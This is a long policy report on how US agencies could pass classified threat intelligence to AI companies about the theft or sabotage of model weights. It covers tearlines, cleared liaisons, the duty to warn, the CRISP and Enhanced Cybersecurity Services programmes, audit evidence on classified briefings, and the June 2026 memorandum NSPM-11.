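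A witness before Canada's Parliament, quoted on openparliament.ca, described competitors working alongside government staff on neutral ground. Much of the work is technical. Early in the scheme, UKAuthority's *National Cyber Security Centre says it still has roles to fill* listed vacancies in internet-connected devices, web application security and telecoms. More recent participants have worked on satellite navigation risks in aviation and on a system for sharing threat data. The NCSC reports that hosts rated over 80% of them "valuable" or better. That rating measures their use to the government, not how quickly their employers receive warnings.

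Industry 100 does not provide round-the-clock cover. A secondee who comes in for one eight-hour day a week is there for less than 5% of the week's hours, and never overnight. A secondee's Security Check clearance might also be too low for a TOP SECRET report about a human source.

The United States came closer to a standing watch by giving the infrastructure sectors' information-sharing centres, known as ISACs, places on the floor of DHS's cyber operations centre. But in 2015 the National Council of ISACs complained that some still had no place there after four years. A financial industry representative told a House panel that participation helped but that the sector needed more cleared people and faster sharing, according to Defense Daily's *Financial Sector Wants More Security Clearances To Bolster Cyber Threat Information Sharing*. Executive Order 13636 also directed DHS to bring more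 private-sector experts into temporary federal service, but mainly to advise on what kinds of information companies would find useful.

The space industry set up its own watch centre in Colorado Springs in 2023. Visner (2026), testifying for the industry's ISAC, told a House subcommittee that the ISAC had agreements with several US agencies, NATO, and authorities in eight other places, including Britain, France and Taiwan. An industry-run watch centre gives agencies a place to call, but they still need someone there with the right clearance and a secure way to speak to that person.

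An agency can phone a cleared executive at 3 a.m., but on an ordinary line it can tell her little more than to come in. A company liaison on the night shift can read the report as soon as the agency has permission to show it to him. He can tell the analyst which storage system holds the weights and who can restrict access to it at that hour. He might also catch mistakes that an outsider would miss, such as wording an alert in a way that would identify the engineer, or calling a manager who is the engineer's closest friend. He cannot pass the secret to his employer on his own authority, and a liaison who was working for the rival would do serious damage.

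### From the decision to the first protective step

The hours in the table below are illustrative. An agency decides at 3 a.m. on a Saturday to warn the company about the engineer. The report carries an originator-control marking, and the originator takes three hours to consent to the briefing and to one protective step, stopping all bulk copying of the weights. The uncleared company's head of security lives two hours from a field office and gets a one-time read-in. The cleared executive is travelling, five hours from the nearest secure room she can use. Each briefing takes an hour, and the company needs another hour to act.

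| Hours after the decision to warn (illustrative) | Nobody cleared | One cleared executive, far from a secure room | Liaison on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency reaches the recipient | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Originator consents | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Agency finishes checks and approvals | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Recipient is in a secure room | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Briefing ends | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| Company stops bulk copying | 14 | 9 | 5 |

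If nobody at the company is cleared, checks and approvals delay the warning. Eight hours is optimistic on a weekend, when the official who must approve the request may be away. Under the emergency clause, an agent could instead go to the head of security's home without waiting for the originator or the record checks. If the agent arrived at hour 4, the company could act at hour 6, three hours sooner than the company whose cleared executive is in the wrong place.

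Most of the cleared executive's delay is travel time. A secure telephone could remove much of it, and the Department of Homeland Security's *Classified National Security Information Program* (2012) has a section on installing these telephones at private premises that lack their own security approval. If she could reach one by hour 3, her company could act at hour 5, as early as the company with a liaison.

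Even a company with a liaison has to wait for the originating service to approve the request. If the service took the full 24 hours that the rules allow for time-critical requests, all three companies would act at about hour 26, because everyone else would be ready by then. A company that pays for a liaison therefore benefits much less unless the service also has someone on duty who can approve the request.

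Staffing one liaison position around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Covering holidays and illness raises that to five or six cleared employees, which is a large commitment for a warning that may never come. Companies could share the cost of a joint desk if they trusted a competitor's employee to hear about their security failures.

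## What can a company do with a warning it may not repeat?

Suppose the head of security has now heard the full report about the recruited engineer, including his name and the night he plans to copy the model weights. She doesn't run the storage system, and the administrators who could cut off his access have no clearance. She can't tell them the reason or hint at it, because a paraphrase of classified information is also classified. Often the cleared person is someone even further removed from the storage system, such as a general counsel, or a chief executive who would have to ask which team to call.

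She can give an order without explaining it, but suspending the engineer would endanger the source. If 60 people can copy the weights, it is safer to freeze copying for all of them, though a freeze on exactly the planned night would still look suspicious.

How suspicious a freeze looks depends on how often the company normally freezes copying. Suppose the rival service thinks there is a 5% chance that it has a leak, and that a leak would certainly lead to a freeze. If the company normally freezes copying on one random night a year, a freeze on the planned night raises the rival's estimate to about 95%. If it does so on one random night a week, the estimate rises to only about 27%. A company can therefore make its response to a future warning less revealing by making unexplained restrictions routine, though in this example it would lose a night's copying every week.

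Agencies have developed several ways to get the useful part of a warning to people who can't hear the rest.

### Writing a version that uncleared staff can read

American intelligence agencies call the releasable part of a report a tearline, because in paper reports it sat below a line where an officer could tear the page. Intelligence Community Directive 209, ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, has governed tearlines since September 2012. It defines a tearline as text that gives the substance of a more sensitive report without identifying sources, methods or other operational information. A tearline can still be classified. The directive asks for a lower classification only "when possible", so a Secret tearline from a Top Secret report would comply, but an uncleared administrator could not read it.

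An analyst might start with this invented paragraph, classified Secret:

> A source inside the foreign service's operations directorate reports that the service recruited a storage engineer at Company A last November. At a meeting of six officers on 1 March, the engineer's handler said the engineer would copy the weights of the company's newest model to a portable drive on the night of 7 March, during scheduled maintenance. The source has reported accurately for four years.

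The analyst first removes everything that points to the source: his workplace, the meeting, the number of officers and his record. The exact night has to go as well, since only people who knew the plan could have supplied it. So does the engineer's job, because the rival may have recruited only one storage engineer. An unclassified version might then read:

> A foreign intelligence service plans to use a person with authorised access to steal model weights from a US AI company during March. The person is likely to copy the files to removable storage. The source is potentially credible.

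The company has lost much of the warning's precision. The original identified one person to watch on one night, while the new version covers 60 people on 31 nights, or 1,860 combinations. If the agency sends the text to five companies to hide which one is the target, four of them will search for a spy who isn't there. The source labels are also crude. ODNI provides two for unevaluated threat reports: "undetermined", when there is too little information to judge, and "potentially credible", when the agency has some basis for believing the source. A source who has been reliable for four years gets the same label as one the agency has only slight reason to trust.

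One more cut produces an action-only alert, which leaves out the reason altogether:

> Until 31 March, block all copying of model weights to removable storage. Require a second person to approve any other bulk transfer of weights.

The head of security can forward this to anyone. It exposes little about the source, but it gives the administrators no way to adapt. If the engineer decides to upload the files instead, a colleague who thinks he is doing routine work may approve the transfer. The company also can't judge whether the danger justifies the disruption. After several alerts with no visible threat, staff may start making exceptions.

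The Department of Energy has considered alerts of this kind for utilities. Karen Evans, then the new head of its cybersecurity office, told Congress she planned to turn intelligence into reports that companies could act on immediately, according to a summary in PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The reports would explain what to do but leave out details of the threat that might be classified, so readers wouldn't necessarily need clearances.

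The electricity industry also has a partial solution to ignored alerts. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, sends out unclassified security alerts with protective measures. Ball (2025) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Michael Ball* that, for some levels of alert, NERC can require companies to report their progress on these measures. An AI company might take an unexplained alert more seriously if it had to report what it did in response.

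### Who approves the wording

The originating agency approves every tearline. Another intelligence agency can request one through a designated contact and propose wording, but it has to say who will read the text and how they will use it. ODNI allows seven days to answer a routine request, and 24 hours if the threat to "U.S. persons" or to the country, including its critical infrastructure, is imminent. American companies generally count as US persons in intelligence law, so a theft planned for tomorrow would probably qualify. As with requests to release originator-controlled reports, the originating agency must give a reason if it refuses, and the requester can appeal.

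The company can't make the request itself, but it can influence the wording. Before the head of security leaves the read-in, she can ask the briefing officers to request an instruction her administrators would understand. She knows what the storage system can do, but the analyst may not. The agency would then send the originator a specific sentence to approve, with an agreed list of actions. This matters most for reports under originator control, because she might otherwise take a step the originator had not allowed.

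In principle, many warnings should arrive with a tearline, because agencies must include one with most originator-controlled reports that contain threat information. If a raw, unevaluated report identifies a specific American target, the tearline must be unclassified. The report on the engineer seems to meet that description. But the directive also lets agencies leave certain material out of tearlines, including compartmented intelligence, anything that would identify a source, and counterintelligence information, which almost by definition covers a foreign service's recruitment of an engineer.

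An agency could therefore comply by telling the company only that a foreign service wants its weights, which the company has probably assumed for years.

The rules require a tearline to be consistent with the facts and judgments in the original, so an analyst can't protect the source by blaming outside hackers. Agencies must also tell recipients promptly if their view of the source changes. If they later decide that the source invented the engineer's recruitment, the company should hear that it can lift its restrictions.

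Delay is a common complaint about the whole system. One organisation told GAO that the FBI had briefed it on a cyber threat about five months after the threat was identified. In a 2025 update, GAO listed plans by CISA and others to make it easier to declassify and release the unclassified parts of threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address. Indicators are easier to extract from a secret report than a human source's account is, because an address often makes sense without any explanation of who found it.

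### The duty to warn

The tearline rules do not require an agency to contact a particular company. But American intelligence agencies have a separate duty to warn people in danger, under Intelligence Community Directive 191. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the directive in July 2015, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed it in April 2026.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015) explains that an intelligence agency must warn the intended victim, or whoever is responsible for protecting the victim, when it has credible and specific information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans, and the target can be a place of business.

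Agencies can waive the duty to warn if a warning would unduly endanger government staff, sources, methods or operations. They can also waive it if the intended victim already knows of the threat, is at risk only because they are taking part in an armed conflict, or is reasonably believed to be a terrorist, drug trafficker or violent criminal. To protect a source, they may deliver the warning anonymously. Rick Francona, a former intelligence officer, recalled that a CIA team in northern Iraq in 1995 said they were from the State Department when they had to warn an American missionary of an Iranian plot to kill him.

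Stealing model weights falls outside these terms because the theft hurts nobody. *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?*, a post on the blog emptywheel, raised the wider question soon after the directive appeared. Under the directive's fairly clear wording, the duty extends to a cyberattack only if the attack threatens death, serious injury or kidnapping. Ordinary sabotage of a training run would not qualify, but a plan to bomb a data centre with staff inside would. A plot to tamper with a model that controls medical equipment might also qualify, if the plotters meant to injure patients.

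The duty could apply to the engineer's case if his handlers had threatened to hurt him unless he copied the weights. He would then be the intended victim, and the agency would owe the warning to him or to people responsible for protecting him. The agency might never have to tell the company that it was about to lose its model.

Congress recently strengthened the procedure without extending it to theft or sabotage. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires an agency that warns a US person inside the country to notify the FBI director immediately, and requires the FBI to keep a record of each notice. It also requires the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop guidance on defending AI technology against theft and sabotage by hostile states. That guidance may be classified or unclassified, but it concerns general weaknesses and defences rather than a plot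 against one firm.

Lawmakers could extend the duty to the theft of advanced models. Agencies would then have to justify silence rather than disclosure. But the exception for sources would still cover the hardest cases, and the agency itself would decide when it applies. Anonymous delivery would also work badly for warnings about an insider. A company that gets an unsigned message accusing an engineer can't tell whether it came from the FBI, a personal enemy or a rival that wants him fired.

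### Keeping the secret inside a network service

Companies can also benefit from a secret without receiving it. In 2013, DHS set up Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, a programme in which approved network providers used classified information to protect customers who never saw it. CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* (2021) named AT&T, Lumen and Viasat as the providers and described three services:

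- blocking connections to specified malicious domain names
- filtering out emails that matched specified malicious criteria
- analysing records of network traffic and alerting the customer to malicious activity

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service controls its stolen-data operation through a particular domain. CISA gives the domain name to the provider, which adds it to a protected filter. When malicious software on a customer's machine tries to reach the domain, the filter blocks the connection. The customer is safer even though nobody there knows which agency found the domain or how.

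Customers bought the service commercially. A DHS diagram shows classified indicators going to the provider and only optional statistics coming back to the government. CISA said it did not monitor customers' networks or collect their communications. The programme began as a service for approved critical infrastructure firms, but by 2021 any organisation based in the United States could join. An American AI company could therefore have enrolled without proving that it was critical infrastructure or getting any employees cleared.

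The filter can act only on what it can detect in network traffic, so it would miss an engineer carrying out a portable drive. A customer may also struggle to investigate a blocked connection without knowing what the provider suspected, and might clean one machine while the attacker stays on another. Blocking can also reveal part of the secret. When a domain stops working for many American companies at once, its owner can work out that somebody has identified it.

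It is unclear whether the programme still operates. CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, the entry for its privacy assessment, is now in an archive that the agency labels as outdated and possibly inconsistent with current programmes, which suggests closure but doesn't confirm it. Lumen's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services* still advertised the service in May 2025 and described the company as one of only three carriers approved to sell it outside the federal government. An AI company should ask a provider whether it still receives new classified indicators, because a filter that runs on old ones would offer little beyond an ordinary commercial product. CISA doesn't appear to be expanding this kind of work. Its 2027 budget proposal would cut CyberSentry, another intrusion-detection programme, by 75%, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

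### Sending company data to the people with the secrets

The electricity industry does the reverse. In the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), utilities send network data to analysts who can examine it alongside government intelligence. The Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), part of NERC, manages the programme with the Department of Energy.

A participating company pays a fee and installs a device that collects data from its business network. Analysts, including some at the department's national laboratories, look for signs of known attackers and for patterns across companies. They send their findings to the company, and the E-ISAC shares some with utilities outside the programme. According to the E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026), participants keep ownership of their data and can consult the analysts directly. The programme is also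 open to oil and gas companies and to organisations that support the energy sector.

Few sharing schemes match CRISP's scale. Ball, who heads the E-ISAC, said that its participants serve more than 90% of US electricity customers. Smaller utilities have had help from a federal programme that cost about $3 million a year. He also said that CRISP had reported on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, in October 2022, seven months before the public warning. Ball was asking Congress for more money when he said this, but the example shows that CRISP can alert participants to a threat before others hear about it. The Department of Energy's *CESER Strategic Plan 2026–2030* still includes CRISP.

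The main attraction for an AI company is that investigators would not have to reveal whom they suspected. If the company already sends everyone's access records to a secure centre, analysts there can check the engineer's without asking for them. They might see that he had opened the weights directory 14 times in a week, while his colleagues averaged two. The company could then receive an alert about unusual access that relied on its own data and did not mention a source in a foreign service.

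CRISP as it stands couldn't do this, because network data shows only part of what staff do with files. An AI version would need internal access records, which would let the government see who works on which model and perhaps how the company trains it. Employees and foreign customers might object. The records would also be valuable to any spy who got into them. Utilities had a reason to accept CRISP because the E-ISAC keeps its work separate from NERC's enforcement staff. AI companies would probably want the same assurance that their records would not reach a regulator.

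They would also want legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limited companies' liability when they shared threat data, but it expired in September 2025. Congress revived it temporarily, and the American Public Power Association's *Grid Security Issue Brief* (2026) describes an extension to 30 September 2026. A company would need to check the current law before sending anything.

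### Choosing a method for each threat

The table gives a judgement of how well each method would work for an AI company. The last column assumes a new scheme modelled on CRISP.

| Threat | Releasable version | Duty to warn | Sealed network service | Company data sent to analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer copies weights to a drive | Poor | Only if someone faces violence | None | Good, with access records |
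| Hackers take weights over the network | Good, if there are usable indicators | None | Good | Good |
| A copy of the model is already abroad | Fair | None | None | Good, with a way to identify the model |
| Someone tampers with training software | Good, if many firms use the software | Only if meant to injure people | Poor | Fair, with software records |

In the engineer's case, the best option today is to brief one person fully and give the administrators an originator-approved instruction that states only the action to take. A releasable version of the warning would be too vague on its own, and no existing scheme collects the records analysts would need to find him independently.

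Hackers who take weights over the network are easier to catch, because the files are large. A terabyte takes more than two hours to send over a gigabit-per-second line. A network provider could notice the transfer and stop it before it finished, particularly if the provider had a secret list of addresses the attackers used. The attackers could evade a simple volume check by sending the files slowly over several weeks.

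If someone has already taken a copy of a model, it is too late to block traffic, and the first task is to find out whose model it is. An intelligence agency may have seen suspicious files on a foreign server but be unable to say so. The company could give the agency a digital fingerprint of its model's weights, which is a short code calculated from the weight files, and the agency could secretly check for a match. Even a small change to the files would alter an ordinary fingerprint, so the company might also need to supply test questions that its model answers in a distinctive way. The agency could use these if it could run the copy or query it remotely.

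How easily an agency can disguise a warning about sabotage depends on where the tampering occurs. If someone has altered a software library that hundreds of firms use, the agency can tell all of them to replace it without revealing which firm was the target. A warning that one company's training data is corrupt is much harder to disguise. The company may have to halt its training run, and a run on 50,000 chips at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour costs $2.4 million a day. Few executives would accept that loss because of an unexplained alert, so someone who can authorise the halt needs to hear at least part of the reason.

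The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a bill from May 2026, would have the NSA run a three-year pilot to share intelligence with AI companies about theft, sabotage and other foreign threats. The agency could use cleared company employees, classified annexes and tearlines, which are releasable versions of classified intelligence. Companies could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or mitigate malicious foreign activity, and they would need the NSA's express permission to pass it to anyone outside the eligible companies and the intelligence agencies. If the weak point were a small supplier that did no work for the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, the AI company would need that permission before warning it.

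## Have classified briefings made companies safer?

Nobody has shown publicly that classified briefings have made companies safer. None of the main evaluations compares briefed companies with similar unbriefed ones or counts the thefts that briefings prevented. The best numbers come from a test of secret technical data, not briefings. Auditors have mostly checked whether agencies followed the rules.

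### The 2011–12 defence pilot

In 2011 the Pentagon began giving the internet providers of 17 defence contractors secret NSA signatures, which are patterns that identify malicious code. The providers scanned the contractors' incoming email, quarantined messages that matched a signature and redirected traffic heading for malicious sites. DHS later built its sealed network service on the same idea.

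About halfway through the pilot's planned 90 days, William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, said it had revealed "hundreds of signatures we wouldn't previously have seen" and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, according to the Pentagon's *Sharing Intelligence Helps Contractors Strengthen Cyber Defenses*.

A study that the Pentagon commissioned from Carnegie Mellon University was less encouraging. The Pentagon gave it to Congress in January 2012 but did not publish it. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of a Washington Post report on the study, the pilot detected 52 cases of malicious activity, but only two of those detections, about 4%, came from NSA data that the companies did not already have.

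The researchers also found that early signatures were "stale when deployed", according to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*. They were more positive about the arrangement itself, saying that internet providers could be trusted with the NSA's data and that companies with weaker defences stood to gain more.

Lynn's figure of hundreds of intrusions and the study's count of 52 may both be right, because one malicious email sent to 200 employees could count as 200 attempts or as one case. But Lynn did not say how many intrusions the companies would have stopped anyway, and the study suggests they would have stopped most.

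The count has limits too. The published summaries mention no comparison group that went without the NSA's data. With only 52 cases, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. The count also gives routine malware the same weight as a serious spying operation, even though the whole pilot might have been justified if one of the two extra detections had prevented the theft of plans for a fighter jet.

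General Keith Alexander, who led the NSA, accepted part of the criticism. He told a House panel in 2012 that some early results were "not much different" from what companies got on their own, and he blamed the government for that, Defense Daily reported. He said the NSA had since learned to share faster and that dissatisfied companies had come back.

That last claim may have been premature. In October 2012 a Pentagon spokesman confirmed that five of the 17 companies had withdrawn during the pilot, along with one internet provider. Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012) reported that four of the five were considering a modified version in which the government would give them signatures directly, so they apparently still wanted the data but not the paid service that came with it.

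### What the audits found

GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) drew on interviews with 14 federal agencies and seven bodies outside the federal government, such as industry councils. Interviewers asked open-ended questions about what helped and hindered the sharing of cyber threat information. Thirteen of the 21 organisations named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as a problem, ten said warnings came late, and nine said they lacked information they could act on.

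Open-ended questions probably undercount complaints, since some people will not think to mention a problem. Two-thirds of the interviewees were agencies that send warnings, so the survey is weaker evidence about the companies that receive them. Of the seven outside bodies, four complained about access to classified or sensitive material, four about a lack of useful content and three about lateness.

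The FBI warning that came five months late concerned attacks on election officials in October 2021. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration said they sometimes read classified reports that a foreign group had targeted a transport company, with the company's name hidden under rules protecting Americans' identities. They could not warn the company until they got the name released.

In the same review, 20 of the 21 organisations said that strong ties between agencies and industry helped them share information, and no complaint was as common.

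GAO also recommended that the government measure results, and that CISA assess whether its mix of sharing methods was the best. The government had not fully carried out either recommendation when GAO last updated its public record. In September 2025, CISA sent GAO agendas and notes from monthly classified briefings for infrastructure companies, but it sent no evidence that it had comprehensively assessed the briefings against its other sharing methods.

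The latest audit of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act is the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). Inspectors general from seven departments and offices examined 2023 and 2024 and concluded that sharing had improved. They were checking compliance, and they generally counted sharing between agencies as timely if it happened "as quickly as operationally possible", so a warning that took months to declassify could still count as timely.

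They also recorded complaints much like the companies' own. A Treasury security team said that warnings from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had become active. Treasury staff added that other agencies usually classified their threat information, which made it hard to use, and often removed the context when they declassified it. Treasury has these problems despite having plenty of cleared staff, so clearing more people at companies will not solve them.

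CISA shut down Enhanced Cybersecurity Services, one of the sealed services, in December 2023. According to GAO, only about 15 organisations were using it in October 2022. CISA shared no classified indicators in 2024, having decided that using them cost more in technology and staff than "any assumed successes warranted".

Of the seven departments and offices in the audit, only the Justice Department reported sharing classified indicators with private companies in 2024. Agencies gave companies fewer classified indicators for their computers to use that year, but cleared more people in the private sector to receive classified information. DHS granted 396 clearances, up from 256 in 2023, and the FBI authorised 19, up from 12, though seven of the 19 were still under investigation when the auditors reported.

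### What the automated system shows

CISA also runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system through which agencies and companies exchange unclassified technical signs of attacks. Because the system doesn't require clearances, its results give some idea of how much secrecy is to blame for poor results. The figures below come from a 2025 review by the DHS inspector general, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

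| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants outside the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 87 |

The number of indicators is a poor measure of how many companies are safer. It fell sharply in 2022 because one federal agency stopped contributing, and recovered in 2024 because one cybersecurity company joined. That company supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. Meanwhile, the number of participants outside the federal government fell by almost two-thirds between 2020 and 2024.

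The system costs about $1 million a month to run. The auditors asked 135 participants what they thought of it, and only ten replied, all private organisations. They called it useful, but participants who had stopped paying attention to the alerts were probably less likely to answer.

Secrecy is only part of the problem, because companies can also lose interest in unclassified warnings, especially when they get millions of indicators without being told which ones matter. The Congressional Research Service found similarly mixed results across the government's wider partnerships with infrastructure companies. Some partnerships drew little interest, while others seem to have helped create active communities.

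### The 2015 Act in late 2026

The long-term authority for the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act expired in September 2025. Congress has since extended the Act's liability protections, which also cover antitrust claims, through short-term spending bills, with some lapses. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that the current extension runs to 11 December 2026 and that banks, utilities and other industries want one lasting until 2035.

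Long-term renewal of the Act is stalled in the Senate. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will not support it without an amendment restricting government pressure on social media companies, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). On 8 December, Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) reported that House lawmakers had introduced another stopgap bill, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again.

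The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. He also wanted the Act to cover distillation attacks, which copy a model using its outputs.

A lapse would mainly affect what companies send to the government and to each other. An agency could still brief a cleared executive, because its authority to do so comes from elsewhere.

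### Ukraine and Volt Typhoon

Two recent episodes suggest that governments can do more for companies by releasing intelligence than by briefing a few people in secret.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the American and British governments made an unusual amount of intelligence public. In January, Britain named a Ukrainian politician it said Moscow was considering as the country's new leader. In early February, American officials described a Russian plan to film a fake attack as an excuse for war. The releases did not stop the invasion, but they made Russia's excuses harder to believe. They also showed that agencies could release sensitive findings quickly when political leaders wanted them to.

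CISA urged American organisations to strengthen their defences under the slogan "Shields Up", and agencies gave classified briefings to companies that Russia might attack. On 21 March, President Joe Biden warned publicly that Russia was exploring options for cyberattacks on the United States. No major destructive attack on American infrastructure became public in the following months.

That record has several possible explanations. The warnings may have led companies to fix weaknesses, Russia may have held back because it feared retaliation, or it may never have intended a large attack. General warnings did not protect everyone. On the morning of the invasion, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network run by Viasat, affecting customers in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

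The Chinese state hacking group Volt Typhoon is a better test of what context can add, because the hackers mostly used tools already present on their victims' systems and so left few of the signatures that a filter could catch. CRISP alerted utilities to the group well before Microsoft and the governments of the United States and four allies described it publicly in May 2023.

In February 2024 American agencies said that the group was positioning itself to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis, and that it had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years. This was probably the most important information for executives, because a water company with no secrets worth stealing might have ignored a Chinese spying campaign but had good reason to worry about sabotage. The company could learn this from a public notice, without getting security clearances for its staff.

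A more specific warning reached the municipal electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. In November 2023 the FBI phoned its general manager to say that the utility appeared to have been compromised. The call helped because the utility had not noticed the hackers, but Dragos, a security firm that investigated, found that they had been in the network for more than 300 days.

Neither episode shows the effect of a classified briefing on its own, because in both, officials also used public statements and ordinary contact with companies, which reached far more people.

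### Whether context changes decisions

The table sets the usual complaints beside the answers that officials give or could reasonably give.

| Complaint | Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Too late | Treasury staff got warnings weeks or months after attackers became active | Alexander said in 2012 that the NSA had fixed the delays in its pilot |
| Too vague | An industry council told GAO that bulletins needed specific indicators | More detail could expose the source |
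| Already known | 50 of the pilot's 52 detections did not depend on new NSA data | Companies do not always notice attacks on them |
| Nothing to act on | Nine of 21 organisations raised this with GAO | Context can change what executives decide to spend or risk |

The last reply is the strongest. Suppose an AI company's chief executive thinks there is a 2% chance that a foreign state will steal its model weights this year, which would cost the company $1 billion. A new security system would halve the risk, preventing an average loss of $10 million, but it costs $30 million, so she does not buy it. Then a classified briefing persuades her that the chance is 10%. The system would prevent an average loss of $50 million at that level of risk, so she buys it, even though the briefing gave her no technical details.

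Officials could test this claim. CISA could brief half of a group of similar utilities this month and the rest three months later, then compare how many in each half had replaced old equipment or restricted access during those three months. It could publish the result without publishing the intelligence. Nothing in the audits suggests that any agency has tried this.

Officials can also argue that their successes are secret. This is partly fair, since neither the FBI nor a bank would want to announce that a briefing had exposed a spy, but failures stay secret too. When CISA dropped classified indicators, it had access to the classified record and still judged them too expensive for what they achieved.

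On balance, the evidence on technical indicators favours the critics, especially for companies that already have good security. The case for briefing executives is plausible but untested. It has some indirect support, because almost everyone GAO interviewed considered relationships important.

Large AI developers are probably more like the pilot's defence contractors than a small-town utility, so secret lists of malicious addresses would likely help them little. But a human source might report that one of a developer's engineers is working for a foreign intelligence service, which the developer is unlikely to know already. None of these evaluations measured the value of such a warning.

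## What threat intelligence do AI companies get from governments now?

The clearest public example of American intelligence reaching AI companies is an openly published September 2026 advisory about Chinese firms copying those companies' models. Presidential orders from June 2026 allow the government to share much more, including classified intelligence about a particular threat, but it is much harder to tell whether companies have received any.

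### What Memorandum 11 orders

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, is mostly about getting AI into the military and the intelligence agencies. One paragraph, section 4(c), concerns protecting the companies that make it. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director must develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships may include:

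- threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and cyber security at data centres
- technical support like that for defence suppliers

The officials have to develop partnerships, but everything on the list is optional, so they could comply by running joint exercises without sharing any intelligence. Companies are also free to decline, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* points out. A company that wants warnings can't insist on them, because the memorandum creates no enforceable rights.

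Section 4(c) gives no task to the FBI, which investigates foreign spies inside the United States, or to DHS, which sponsors clearances for infrastructure staff. These two agencies would matter most in the case of the recruited engineer, and both can still help under their own authority. The memorandum's call for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" appears in a passage about giving government staff the newest models without delay.

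Help with vetting might be the most useful item for catching the engineer. If the company regularly sent an agency the names of the 60 people who can copy its model weights, the agency could object to the engineer without explaining why, and the company could move him to other work. But if the agency objected only when it had intelligence about someone, each objection would amount to an accusation of spying, and the engineer's handlers would see it that way too. His removal would attract less attention if the agency also objected to people for ordinary reasons, such as large undisclosed debts. Some innocent employees would then lose their access without learning why, so the company would need a fair way to reassign them.

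The NSA already offers defence suppliers free services, including scans for weaknesses in systems exposed to the internet and a filter that blocks connections to malicious domains. An AI company could use these without getting security clearances for its staff.

Two other parts of the memorandum could eventually lead to more warnings. One requires the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the United States. Agencies that study a rival's AI programme closely are more likely to notice a stolen American model in it. That part provides for sharing the findings with allies but doesn't mention companies. The other starts work on a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help agencies when needed. Some might serve as liaison staff, although the memorandum doesn't specify whether they would have clearances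 or could keep working for AI companies.

### If a company loses its government contracts

Section 3(b) of the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law permits. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule also covers a company's work as a subcontractor.

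An agency may make an exception for up to a year, and threat intelligence sharing is one of the reasons the memorandum lists. The agency's head must personally report each exception in writing to two of the president's senior assistants within 30 days. A company in a dispute with the government could therefore keep receiving warnings if an agency head were willing to defend the exception to the White House.

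The exception may help the government more than the company. Its text doesn't specify which way the intelligence should flow, so an agency could use the exception to keep receiving a company's reports about hackers without sending anything back.

A company that loses a contract could also lose the clearances it got through the contract route, since those depend on classified work. Its head of security might then lose access to secrets just as relations with the government broke down. An agency could still share classified information with her under the emergency clause in Executive Order 13526, which doesn't require a contract. This is a practical risk, since in August 2026 the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the limits the company had placed on military uses of its models.

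### What happened by the October deadline

The officials had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop the partnerships. It is unclear what they had delivered by then. Section 4(c) doesn't require a public report, and some details may be in a classified annex that the memorandum ordered for early September.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August that "a lot of conversations" were under way with companies, especially those that make frontier models. He was talking about the NSA's access to the companies' models, rather than their access to its intelligence. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* reported that he did not name the companies.

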